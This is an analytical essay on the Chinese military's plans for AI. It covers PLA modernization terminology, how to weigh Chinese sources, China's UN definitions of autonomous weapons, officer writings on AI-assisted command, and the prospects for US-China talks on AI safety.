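# Chinese military interest in AI and the prospects for US-China cooperation on AI safety

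## The Chinese military, its terms for AI, and how to read the sources

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party and, in practice, of the Chinese state. Its leaders expect artificial intelligence (AI) to transform warfare and have written that expectation into their modernization plans. The United States, the adversary against which the PLA measures itself, is also building military AI. On 14 May 2024 in Geneva, envoys from the two governments held their first official meeting on the dangers of AI. According to early accounts summarized in The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024), the Chinese side complained about US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and remote computing to China, and the American side raised China's possible misuse of AI.

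### Who commands the PLA

The Party founded the PLA in 1927 and runs it through the Central Military Commission (CMC), whose chairman, Xi Jinping, is also the Party's general secretary and China's president. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) lists four services (Army, Navy, Air Force and Rocket Force) and four supporting arms, for space, cyberspace, information support and logistics. The CMC also controls the paramilitary police and the militia. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* explains that there are technically two commissions, one of the Party and one of the state. The state body mirrors the Party one, and Xi chairs both.

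China's foreign ministry belongs to the government, but the military answers to the Party. A diplomat's promise to Washington about military AI would therefore affect the troops only if the Central Military Commission turned it into orders.

The commission had 11 members when Xi came to power, and only he and General Zhang Shengmin remain. Xi appears to have removed or sidelined more than 100 senior officers since 2022. The Party raised Zhang to the Politburo, its top governing body, on 29 October 2026, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). The US Defense Department judged in 2025 that the purges could improve readiness in the long term but would "very likely risk short term disruptions". The purges also make Chinese military writing harder to interpret, because an essay by a general who has since been purged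 is weak evidence of what the PLA now wants.

### Mechanized, informatized, intelligentized

The PLA describes its modernization in three stages. In simple terms, mechanization brings in advanced machinery, informatization adds networks, information systems and data, and intelligentization adds AI and other emerging technologies (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul 2026, *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology).

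PLA writers used the war in Syria as a case in which the stages overlapped. A December 2020 article in the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, described the Syrian and Turkish armies as highly mechanized and the American and Russian armies as highly informatized and moving toward the next stage. (*Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines* (2020), from Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, has the passage in English.) A better example of intelligentization comes from the PLA's own purchasing, though it is a request rather than a working system. Probasco and colleagues found a notice asking for a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once, over distances of more than 200 miles.

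Mechanization became the goal in the 1950s and informatization in the 1990s. Xi added intelligentization to the guidelines in 2020, and the Party's formula since then has been the "integrated development" of all three, so the PLA does not intend to finish one stage before it starts the next. The *PLA Daily* article gave a practical reason for the hurry. On this account, informatization had produced a flood of data, true and false mixed together, that was increasingly hard to turn into useful information, and AI is partly meant to solve that problem.

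No Chinese law or white paper defines intelligentized warfare, as the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai points out. The magazine treats a definition by Senior Colonel Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University as representative. Li describes an integrated war across land, sea, air, space and the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains, in which forces use intelligentized weapons and matching tactics on the foundation of an Internet of Things. (The cognitive domain is the PLA's name for the perceptions, beliefs and reasoning behind people's decisions.) This definition is partly circular, since it uses the word "intelligentized", and very broad. An officer could count either a program that summarizes foreign news or a swarm of armed drones as progress towards intelligentization.

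### Machines that advise, machines that act, and promises about both

A decision support system is software that gathers and analyses information and recommends actions to a commander, who still decides. Probasco and colleagues give the US Maven Smart System and Ukraine's Delta as examples. An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without another human decision.

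Human control is the requirement that a person, not a machine, makes a given military decision. What counts as control is disputed. The *PLA Daily* article described a progression for uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles, from direct human operation through human assistance and human authorization to full autonomy, with a "machine self-adaptive" mode at the end. A drone that fires only after an operator approves would sit in the middle, but an operator who has three seconds to approve and sees only what the software displays has little control. Decision support systems raise the same problem, because a tired staff officer who accepts every recommendation has handed over the decision even though the system is not an autonomous weapon.

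Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. It depends on some of the weapons surviving that attack. This is one reason states spread them across land, sea and air, and why they are alarmed by anything that makes their hidden launchers or submarines easier to find.

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's weapons. The US and Chinese militaries already hold regular talks on safety at sea, and in September 2024 the American commander for the Indo-Pacific spoke by video over the Defense Telephone Link with the head of the PLA's Southern Theater Command. Such measures work only while both sides respond. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Department of War's annual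 report to Congress, says that the PLA ignored a call request from the top US general late in 2024. The department infers from a series of cancellations that Beijing uses military contacts to reward or punish. The incident channel, a direct line for reporting serious AI incidents that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up, would also be a confidence-building measure.

Verification is how one party to an agreement can check that another is keeping it. Satellite photographs can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether it has changed the software inside a drone.

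Besides official envoys, experts and former officials from both countries discuss these issues in unofficial meetings, often called Track 2 dialogue, which do not bind their governments.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. In English, as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains, safety means preventing harm in general, including harm from faulty things, while security often implies an adversary. For example, an overheating reactor is a safety problem, while a saboteur at the gate is a security problem.

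The AI dialogue that the US and China agreed to open in 2026 shows how *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, can obscure what the two governments are discussing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would work towards best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Domino Theory reported. In English, that is a security concern, because it is about who gets the model. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had urged the two countries to "check brakes before setting off", which is much closer to safety because it is about whether the machine will stop. The Chinese announcement gave no details of the talks' scope or content, as AI Safety in China's *China-US Launch AI Dialogue* noted. If it had promised talks on "AI *anquan*", Bessent and Xie could each have taken the phrase to mean his own concern, and neither side's negotiators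 would have known whether to prepare to discuss stolen models or AI that humans can't control. The two governments also use different terms for the technology. The Trump administration now calls advanced AI "super intelligence" (SI) in its dealings with China, while Beijing's own texts say AI.

The ambiguity can make agreement look closer than it is. The English version of a Chinese industry pledge on testing AI models promised "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace took the pledge as evidence of a surprising consensus among developers in both countries on safeguards against catastrophic risks. In *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), China Media Project called a consensus worth hoping for, but cautioned that the search for one should not hide how China views AI and its strategic importance. The same caution applies to China's first national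 standards on "AI security". The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that these standards deal with current harms, not the emerging risks of the most advanced models. An American who heard that Beijing had adopted standards on AI *anquan* could easily assume they covered those emerging risks.

Better translation would help, but only up to a point. Xiao, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, argues that as AI systems grow more autonomous and opaque, governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. In a crisis, they may therefore be unable to apply the English distinction between safety and security.

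The United States and China both know they have a vocabulary problem. The Pentagon and the PLA held the first meeting of their Terms and Translations Working Group in June 2024. In the Track 2 dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, the two teams saw a need for two glossaries of AI terms, one by American experts and one by Chinese experts.

### Which Chinese sources carry weight

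Outsiders know the PLA mostly through what Chinese people and institutions choose to publish. Mattis (2015), in *Observations on PLA Studies*, warned that most published opinions on tactics are not statements of what the PLA intends, and that their weight depends on the author and the author's post. The written sources, roughly from most to least authoritative, are Party decisions and leaders' speeches, government white papers, commentary in the *PLA Daily*, articles by named officers, and engineering papers.

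Party decisions and leaders' speeches come first among the sources because the PLA has to act on them. Their typical fault is propaganda, often in the form of claims that goals were met on time. In July 2019 a defence white paper still described mechanization as unfinished. The official target date was 2020, and on 26 November 2020 the defence ministry declared mechanization "basically accomplished". Eighteen days earlier Wu Zhizhong, a researcher at the PLA's own Academy of Military Sciences, had written that the PLA's mechanized and informatized development was "not sufficient". The declaration is good evidence that the leadership wanted attention to move on to the next stage, but it doesn't reliably show what equipment any particular brigade had.

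White papers are government statements written with foreign readers in mind, and they too are prone to propaganda. Chang argued that the white paper *China's Military Strategy* gives no formal direction to military policy and is useful mainly as a sign of how Beijing wants the public to see the PLA. That may go a little too far, because a position published in a white paper is awkward for the government's own diplomats to contradict, which gives it some weight in negotiations.

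USC Libraries' *Jiefangjun Bao (PLA Daily)* identifies the newspaper as the official organ of the Central Military Commission. Its editorials can state the leadership's position very directly. Mahmud (2026), in *China removes 2 top generals from highest military body*, reported that a front-page editorial in August 2026 accused two generals of undermining Xi's authority and causing "immense damage" to combat effectiveness, days before China's legislature removed them from the commission. An ordinary signed article in the same paper carries much less authority. Mattis found that PLA publications often fail to separate the capabilities the military has from those it wants. He also found errors, such as newspaper articles in 2013 that used "regiment" and "brigade" interchangeably for helicopter units, although some regiments had grown to brigade strength.

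Articles by named officers vary most in authority, because the writer may hold a senior post or none at all. When Xu Qiliang, then a vice chairman of the commission, explained the three stages in the *People's Daily* in 2020, he was close to stating policy. Retired officers and academy lecturers lack that authority, yet Mattis (2015), in *No Easy Task*, complained that English-language reports cite them more than they cite senior commanders. He added that some military commentators work in propaganda and write to shape opinion. Books are a little easier to judge. Guidelines from the CNA Corporation, an American research organization, rank a volume with principal editors and an editorial committee above one by a single author.

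Budget advocacy and imitation of American writing also commonly distort what officers write. An officer whose institute would run a new programme has a strong incentive to call it urgent, as officers do in other armed forces, and readers can seldom tell how much of the claimed urgency is salesmanship. Informatization itself looks much like the US idea of network-centric warfare, according to Toyo Keizai. A Chinese essay on AI in command may therefore describe only what its author thinks the Pentagon is doing, not what the PLA plans.

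Engineering papers have the least authority because the engineers who write them speak only for themselves, but they are often the sources closest to the technology. Secrecy rules limit what engineers can publish, so a gap in the published work may mean that nobody is doing the research or that it is too sensitive to print.

Purchasing notices are hard to place in this ranking. In a request for proposal, a buyer, here the PLA, publicly describes a product or service and invites bids. The PLA publishes these requests partly to reach firms outside the traditional arms industry, in line with military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing commercial firms and universities into military development. A buyer has less reason to exaggerate than an editorial writer does. However, Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024 but could see only unclassified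 ones, and found no requests for major weapons systems among them. The notices have since gone offline, so other researchers cannot easily check the findings.

Translation can introduce errors. Probasco and colleagues translated the notices with a language model, then consulted the original Chinese for those they analysed. Some Chinese words also have no English equivalent. *Understanding Weishe* (2025) renders *weishe*, a central term in Chinese strategy, as some combination of deterrence, compellence and coercion. Deterrence sounds defensive to an American reader and coercion does not, so the translator's choice of word can change a weapon's apparent purpose.

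The more authoritative Chinese sources tend to be less detailed. Xi's instruction to pursue intelligentization binds the whole PLA but specifies almost nothing, while the ladder of control modes for uncrewed vehicles comes from a newspaper article with no binding force. No single kind of source is therefore enough. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China’s Intentions* considers documents alongside two other kinds of open evidence, the capabilities China actually builds and its record of behaviour. A claim supported by all three deserves more trust than one based on a striking quotation alone.

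The task is to judge from this evidence what the Chinese military wants from AI and whether agreements with the United States would make either side safer.

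## What Chinese leaders and official documents say about military AI

China's leaders have wanted the armed forces to use AI for about a decade. Their public statements have become more specific about uncrewed weapons but remain vague about almost everything else. During that time, Chinese diplomats at the United Nations have called for human control of weapons, but in wording that gives the PLA wide latitude.

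### From a civilian plan to an instruction from Xi

The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), issued by China's cabinet, the State Council, is mostly about civilian uses of AI. The council wanted AI in courts, hospitals, farms and homes for the elderly. By 2030 it wanted China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Military use is covered in one short section on military-civil fusion, where the council asked for AI to support "command and decision-making, military deduction, defense equipment" and other applications. "Military deduction" here means war-gaming and simulation, so the first two uses would help officers plan and decide.

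The plan also set out how the military was to get the technology. Universities, research institutes, companies and arms makers would coordinate through regular channels, and civilian and military users would exchange inventions and share technical standards and research platforms. The cabinet runs the civilian government, not the PLA, so the plan is better evidence of what Beijing wanted its scientists and firms to work on than of what any commander had to do. The council acknowledged that China lacked major original results in areas including core algorithms and high-end chips. It also asked for AI development to be "safe, reliable, and controllable".

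Two years later came the State Council Information Office's *China’s National Defense in the New Era* (2019), the defence white paper that described mechanization as unfinished. It has one much-quoted sentence on the subject, which says that war is evolving towards its informatized form and that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Toyo Keizai reports that observers regard this as the first use of "intelligentized warfare" in an official document. (The Chinese text has *zhinenghua*, "intelligentized", which the official English version flattens to "intelligent".)

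According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”*, the 2015 white paper had already listed intelligent weapons alongside long-range, stealthy and unmanned ones. In 2019 the government extended the word "intelligent" from equipment to war itself, which was a smaller step than it sounds. Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) took the new wording as a hint that Beijing was aware of a new form of war.

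The white paper also says that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries" and faces a risk of "technology surprise". This may well have been true, but saying so could also help the government justify a larger military budget and reassure neighbouring countries.

In 2019, China's stated policy was to integrate mechanization with informatization and, separately, to speed up the "development of intelligent military". In October 2020, a plenum, or full meeting, of the Party's Central Committee made intelligentization part of the main task by calling for the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization.

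Xi's report to the Party congress in October 2022 was more concrete about forces, calling for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. He also told the military to study the characteristics of informatized and intelligentized war and the laws that govern it. This instruction implies that the leadership did not think the PLA understood this kind of war yet. It also gave officers a reason to write about the subject, which they have done at length.

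In October 2025, the Party's Central Committee adopted recommendations for the current five-year plan (2026 to 2030) that called for unmanned and intelligent forces, the means to counter an enemy's, and an "intelligent military system". In March 2026, the legislature approved a defence budget of 1.91 trillion yuan, about $277 billion and 7% more than the year before. The total does not show how much will be spent on AI. According to *Китай намерен провести модернизацию Вооруженных сил* (2026), from ЦАМТО, a Russian centre that follows the arms trade, officials at that month's legislative session also announced a three-stage roadmap for mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together.

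UA.News' *China unveils AI defence education plan through 2030*, relaying the South China Morning Post, describes a five-year plan for defence education issued jointly by the Party's Publicity Department and a department of the Central Military Commission. The authorities will support a "foundational large model for the defence sector" and hold a contest for young people using intelligent unmanned systems. The plan concerns schools and public education, so the model is more likely to be used for teaching than for military operations. The government has not released the plan's full text.

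### The Politburo session of July 2026

On 30 July 2026, two days before the PLA's anniversary, Xi chaired a Politburo study session on military modernization. Sun Zheng, from the Central Military Commission's strategic planning office, gave the lecture. In Xinhua's official English account, *Xi Focus* (2026), Xi calls for "enhancing military application of unmanned intelligent technologies" and for work on the military's information network, in order "to gradually establish an intelligent military system".

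Xi took much of this language from the five-year plan. TASS's *China to step up unmanned technologies use in army* quotes the same instruction from state television and reports that Xi set two goals for the plan's period. The PLA is to meet the targets for its centenary in 2027 and make "decisive progress" towards basic modernization, which the 2019 white paper had scheduled for 2035. The word "gradually" suggests that he does not expect the intelligent system to be ready for the centenary.

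Xi also asked for rigorous testing under combat conditions, better supervision of major projects and a continued fight against corruption. These requests came after several years of purges, and they suggest, but do not prove, that Xi doubts whether new equipment does what its builders claim.

Xinhua published a summary, not a transcript, so Xi may have said more behind closed doors. The summary contains no programme names, no quantities and no limit on what a machine may decide, and it does not use the words "artificial intelligence". Some foreign retellings add details. According to a background note on the Russian site 72news.ru, the Chinese army started building an intelligent system in July that relies on the mass use of drones. In Xinhua's summary, Xi asks for an intelligent system, but there is no report that work has started and no similar emphasis on drones.

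### A kind of war with no official definition

Xi's "intelligent military system" is meant for a kind of war that Beijing has never officially defined. Analysts therefore use Li Minghai's definition, which lists the domains of such a war and includes intelligentized weapons and the Internet of Things.

Li seems to have adapted his definition from an older one. The PLA's 2011 glossary defined informatized warfare in nearly the same way, with networked information systems as the foundation, informatized weapons as the means, and a similar list of domains that also ended with the cognitive one. Li changed the adjective and the kind of network. His definition therefore shows how a PLA academic fits the new idea into an approved form, but outsiders can learn little from it about how the new kind of war would differ from the last.

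Li's definition also leaves out who decides to fire, which is the most important question for arms control. It covers the network, the weapons, the tactics and the domains, but a force would fit it whether people approved every shot or none. An American negotiator could not use the definition to propose a limit, because it sets no level of autonomy at which intelligentized warfare begins.

In late November 2026, state media announced the first new edition since 2011 of the *Junyu*, the military glossary that fixes the terms Chinese troops use in orders and planning. An article on China National Radio's website, *新版《军语》新词新义折射备战打仗鲜明导向* (2026), cites the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission as saying that the new edition is already in force and that more than 80% of the content has changed. The PLA added entries for "unmanned swarm saturation attack" and "bionic robot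 technology". A saturation attack sends more weapons at once than the defender can shoot down, so the first entry gives official standing to one way of using cheap drones.

The compilers also added categories for new branches such as the cyberspace and information support forces, wrote the past decade's command reforms into the definitions, and included more than 30 core concepts of the Party's military thought under Xi. A good part of the rewriting behind the 80% figure must therefore come from reorganization and politics, though state media have not published a breakdown. More than a fifth of the entry titles contain the character *zhan* (战), "war" or "battle", which the broadcaster offered as proof that the PLA is preparing to fight.

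The compilers describe the book more cautiously than the headlines about drones and robots do. An expert from the Academy of Military Sciences who worked on it told state media that it suits the basic needs of future joint operations "under informatized conditions", which is the language of the previous stage. The *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, was more forward-looking a few days later. According to VietTimes' *Quân đội Trung Quốc sửa đổi hơn 80% thuật ngữ quân sự*, it wrote on 3 December that preparing for intelligentized war requires terms that machines can read, that help forces in different domains work together, and that hold up against an opponent.

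The demand for machine-readable terms is partly practical. Software that turns a commander's order into tasks for several units will fail if the navy and the army use the same word for different things, because a program may act on the wrong meaning where a person on the radio could ask what the speaker meant. The previous edition had more than 8,500 entries, so establishing a common vocabulary is a large preparatory task. None of the state media coverage quotes an entry for intelligentized warfare, so Li's definition, despite its gaps, remains the one to use until one appears.

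### What Beijing says about restraint

China makes its promises about military AI mainly in documents for foreign readers. The most important forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members meet in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. In April 2018 China gave them a position paper that described lethal autonomous weapons by five traits:

1. The weapon carries enough of a charge to kill.
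2. No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of carrying out the task.
3. Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings by itself and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

During the same meetings, the Chinese delegation said it would support a ban on using such weapons, but not on developing them. In 2022 China submitted another paper that used the same five traits to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and added a category of "acceptable" ones. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but humans must always control them and be able to suspend them at any time, and their use must follow the laws of war.

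In December 2021, China published a position paper on military uses of AI in general. It asked all countries, and large ones in particular, to be prudent, to give up the pursuit of absolute military advantage through AI, and to keep weapon systems under human control. The government's latest white paper on arms control, from November 2025, keeps to the same position and lists military AI with outer space and cyberspace as emerging fields that need international rules. China has also taken part in votes and summit declarations on the subject, but it set out its terms in these papers.

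### The five traits and a loitering munition

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose an operator sends one to look for a certain type of air defence radar within a marked zone. The munition is an autonomous weapon because it selects its target and attacks without the operator's approval, even though the operator can call it back until the final dive.

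The table sets the five traits against this munition, first with a working radio link and then after the enemy has jammed it.

| Trait | With a working link | After jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the entire task | No: the operator can intervene | Arguable: a person chose the zone and launched it, but nobody can intervene now |
| Impossible to stop | No | Yes |
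| Kills regardless of target | No: it looks for one type of radar | No |
| Learns and outgrows human expectations | No: its software is fixed | No |

When its link is working, the munition has only one of the five characteristics, and ordinary weapons such as hand grenades have that one too. When the link is jammed and nobody can stop the munition, it has at most three. China calls the five "basic characteristics" and leaves room for more, so the natural reading is that a weapon must have all five to count.

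The fourth trait excludes the most weapons from the ban. The laws of war already forbid weapons that strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately, so a ban limited to such weapons prohibits little that is now legal. The fifth trait excludes nearly everything else, because an army has good reason to freeze a weapon's software after testing it and before issuing it, so probably no military would want a weapon with all five traits.

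The jammed munition shows a second problem, which is that China's papers leave a gap between the two classes. The munition lacks at least two of the traits required for the "unacceptable" class, but no human can suspend it, so it is not "acceptable" either. In a war with heavy jamming, a great many weapons would fall into this gap.

Current Chinese systems fall well outside China's definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons. VietNamNet's *UAV Trung Quốc được điều khiển bởi hệ thống đặc biệt* describes a strike system by the state arms maker Norinco in which software flies the drones, tracks targets and plans the attack, then soldiers confirm the target and order fire. That confirmation is enough to keep the system out of the unacceptable class. The Atlas drone swarm is a harder case. One technician can control up to 96 drones, which launch three seconds apart and recognize targets by themselves,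 according to HK01's *解放軍電動滑板投入實戰 槍械脫手凌空獵殺 無人軍團海陸空集結*. If they reached their targets at the same interval, the technician would have three seconds to judge each attack, for almost five minutes. The swarm still falls outside China's definition because it has an operator and distinguishes between targets, even though HK01 describes its reconnaissance and strikes as "fully autonomous".

### Concern about control, or a definition that costs nothing

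One reading is that Beijing is sincerely worried about losing control of its weapons. The third and fifth traits describe a machine nobody can stop and one that turns into something its makers did not foresee. The worry also suits the political system. In the July session Xi again demanded the Party's "absolute leadership" over the armed forces, and a leader who has removed scores of senior officers has little reason to want weapons he might not be able to control. China has held its position since 2018, when its stated position went further than those of the United States and Russia, which both opposed any new ban.

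On the sceptical reading, Chinese diplomats wrote a definition that covers only weapons nobody is building and leaves out the PLA's own programmes. The proposal to ban use but not development supports this reading, since it would let China finish and stockpile the very weapons it proposed to outlaw. So does the difference in what China tells different audiences. The promises appear in papers for Geneva and in white papers, while Xinhua's account of what Xi told the Politburo, and through it the military, includes a demand for more unmanned and intelligent technology but no mention of human control.

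Both readings can be true, because a government can fear runaway weapons and also make sure that its promise about them doesn't constrain it. The definition doesn't show how sincere the fear is, since no known Chinese programme has had to change because of it. The sceptics have the stronger argument about the definition's practical effect, which so far is close to zero. A rule on human control in the PLA's own regulations would be better evidence, because officers would have to obey it, but Beijing has not published one.

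The demand that humans be able to suspend a weapon at any time is different, because meeting it would put the PLA at a disadvantage in combat. Jamming can cut the link a human needs to suspend a weapon, and it is most likely in the battles for which militaries want autonomy. HK01 reports that the VU-T10, an uncrewed armoured vehicle with a 30-millimetre gun and anti-tank missiles, can navigate and recognize enemies on its own under strong electromagnetic interference. It does not report whether the vehicle may also fire without approval once interference has cut its link. If it may, the weapon fails China's own standard for an acceptable one. If it must hold its fire until the link returns, the PLA has given up some fighting power to meet the standard, which would be real evidence of restraint.

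## What Chinese officers write about AI and command

Chinese leaders' public documents leave open how much a machine may decide in battle. Officers and military researchers discuss the question at length in newspapers and technical journals, much of it for each other. They expect AI to make command faster but worry that the AI available to them is not good enough. When they discuss authority, they usually reserve the final decision for a human commander, though some describe systems that would leave that commander little to decide.

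### Reading in bulk

A single author may not represent anyone else, so some analysts survey many papers together. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick searched a database of Chinese journals for papers from 2020 to 2022 that combined AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". He read 130 relevant papers and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. People at PLA institutions wrote 20 of those, engineers and researchers in the arms industry 16, and academics at other universities 12. Most of the rest gave no affiliation. The writers tended to see AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, but most thought China was still behind. Researchers at Tsinghua University called Chinese military AI "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thought might be an overstatement.

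His sample makes the worry look more widespread than it is, because he chose the 59 papers for their discussion of obstacles and left out the other 71. It also ends in December 2022, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, so it misses most of what Chinese officers have written about language models.

Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 for the RAND Corporation paper *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*. The articles came from 16 academic journals and from official news media. The researchers added journals as one led them to another, and for some papers they had only an abstract. They found far more research on weapons than on logistics, and most of it dealt with the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it.

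The two studies differ on escalation. Most of the writers Bresnick cites thought AI could upset the balance between major powers and make escalation harder to control. Wang and colleagues found little in PLA publications about escalation or about AI escaping human control. The search terms probably explain much of the difference. Searching for "strategic stability" turns up writers who worry about it, while Wang and colleagues read mostly engineering journals, whose authors are more likely to write about subjects like radar jamming. Wang and colleagues also note that the PLA may discuss escalation in classified journals or leave the subject to civilians. Chinese writing on AI and nuclear weapons is a separate literature.

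*China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) draws on a single source, the *PLA Daily*. Lim searched more than 145,000 of its articles, from January 2018 to June 2026, for combinations of keywords and found about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. The newspaper prints nothing without authorization, so Lim treats a claim it has repeated for years as the PLA's institutional position. He does not claim to know what individual officers believe.

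Articles like these show what Chinese officers are allowed to argue in public and what they fear, but they are poor evidence of what the PLA has in service. Wang and colleagues found reports of units in several regions using AI to manage supplies. They found only conceptual discussion of AI that speeds up combat decisions or lets machines fight as a group, with no concrete application or published result.

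### From more sensors to faster decisions

Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, argued for using AI in command in a 2026 issue of *China Military Science*, a leading defence journal. Bloomberg reported on his article in August, and the Ukrainian site InternetUA relayed the report.

Zhu wants the PLA to use sensors to collect vast amounts of data from the battlefield. Software would then fuse the data, combining reports from different sensors into one picture in real time. If a radar detects a ship and a satellite photographs one nearby ten minutes later, for example, the software has to work out whether they are the same ship. Algorithms would use this picture to produce the best plan, and AI would automate decisions as the battle went on.

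The purpose of using AI in command is to be faster than the opponent. PLA writers often use an American idea, the OODA loop, in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. A force that completes the loop faster can move again before its opponent has dealt with the last move, so the opponent keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists.

Gao Kai and Chen Liang, of an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, described such a system in a January 2025 *PLA Daily* article, which Wang and colleagues translate in part. Headquarters would issue a live list of targets without saying which weapon should hit which. A decision support system would estimate what each weapon could do to each target, assign the strikes itself and coordinate the firing, much as a ride-hailing app assigns drivers to passengers.

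Researchers from the PLA and its National University of Defense Technology have tested a more modest system, a "digital chief of staff" for battalion commanders, in a simulated beach landing. According to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, a Romanian account of South China Morning Post reporting, they compared it with five officers who had served 12 years on average. The researchers reported that the system made decisions 43% faster than the officers and recalled important data with more than 90% accuracy when jamming disrupted communications. It also detected that the enemy's reserves were unaccounted for and recommended sending scouts to find them. Digi24 adds that the PLA has reportedly put the system into battalion headquarters, but the simulation is not evidence of that. Focus, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that the developers trained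 it for coastal operations and have not tested it in cities or mountains.

Faster decisions help less if the other steps stay slow. If a brigade needs 20 minutes to find and identify a target, 10 to decide what to do about it and 10 to get a weapon ready to fire, software that cuts the decision time by 43% saves about 4 minutes out of 40. This helps explain why the researchers in Wang and colleagues' sample work on every step of the kill chain, from spotting small targets to guiding missiles. Some are trying to predict what an enemy drone intends, so that the defender does not waste a missile on a decoy.

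Wang and colleagues think AI suits observing and orienting better than deciding. They argue that the models of late 2025 lacked a robust internal picture of how the world works, and that automating the harder decisions would require a large improvement. Newer models may have narrowed that gap. Communications are a separate problem, because a fused battlefield picture depends on data links that the enemy will try to jam. Many of the engineers Bresnick read considered China's links too slow or too fragile.

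Official enthusiasm for AI has nonetheless continued. *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026), a *PLA Daily* article from November whose title means "A brief analysis of how AI empowers", presents studying how AI affects each step of an operation as a key to winning. American military use of AI adds to the urgency. The United States used AI to help plan its air campaign against Iran, and Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) noted an increase that spring in PLA commentary on American wartime use of AI.

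### Who makes the final decision

Lim found almost no support in the *PLA Daily* for replacing commanders with machines. In the newspaper's view, software may sort data and draft options, but a human must decide, because only a human can bear responsibility for a war. Articles that explicitly give the commander the final decision, or responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

This message, which Lim describes as repeated with increasing frequency, appeared more often mainly because the newspaper published more articles about AI. Articles that mention AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, and the share of them making the claim went from 4.7% to 6.1%. Articles that link AI with command roughly tripled, and the share of those making the claim changed little. The counts show that the newspaper kept its position on commanders while its coverage of AI grew rapidly.

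Some Chinese writers seem much more willing to let AI make decisions. Zhu wants AI to automate them, at least in the news reports' translations. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a report by Chai Shan, a Chinese military author, who expects groups of uncrewed aircraft to fight "under the control of artificial intelligence decision-making and management systems". Academics from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology were more cautious in another *China Military Science* article, proposing that people and machines make decisions together, with algorithms helping commanders process information and develop plans.

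The *PLA Daily* printed Gao and Chen's article even though their software would assign strikes by itself. This is consistent with the newspaper's line that "the commander decides" if he can decide early. A commander who approves a list of 60 targets at six in the morning has made the last human decision about all of them if software then picks the weapon and the moment for each attack. The line therefore limits autonomy very little unless the PLA also specifies when the commander decides and what he must know at the time.

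### Weak officers and a suspicious Party

PLA writers have complained for years about the "five incapables", their name for the things that officers often struggle to do:

- judge a situation independently
- understand what higher authorities intend
- make their own operational decisions
- deploy forces
- deal with the unexpected

Decision support systems could help with all five. A program that proposes a deployment gives a weak officer a starting point, and one that tracks the whole battle may warn him of a surprise. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so its officers have had little chance to learn these skills in combat.

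In *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay that drew on PLA purchasing requests, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argued that China's leaders may want such systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim connects this with the purges. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the PLA's last two top officers with substantial operational experience. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of key posts now have permanent holders. A new Central Military Commission is not due until autumn 2027, according to NPR's *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026).

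Lim suggests that Xi may be betting that AI can offset the damage from his own purges. But Xi was urging the PLA to speed up intelligentization in 2017, long before he removed most of the commission, so it is more plausible that the purges have made an existing project more attractive. The purges may also have made the project harder, because mass dismissals followed by promotions produce many commanders who are new or have no recorded decisions. The developers of the digital chief of staff admit that it has nothing to work from in such cases.

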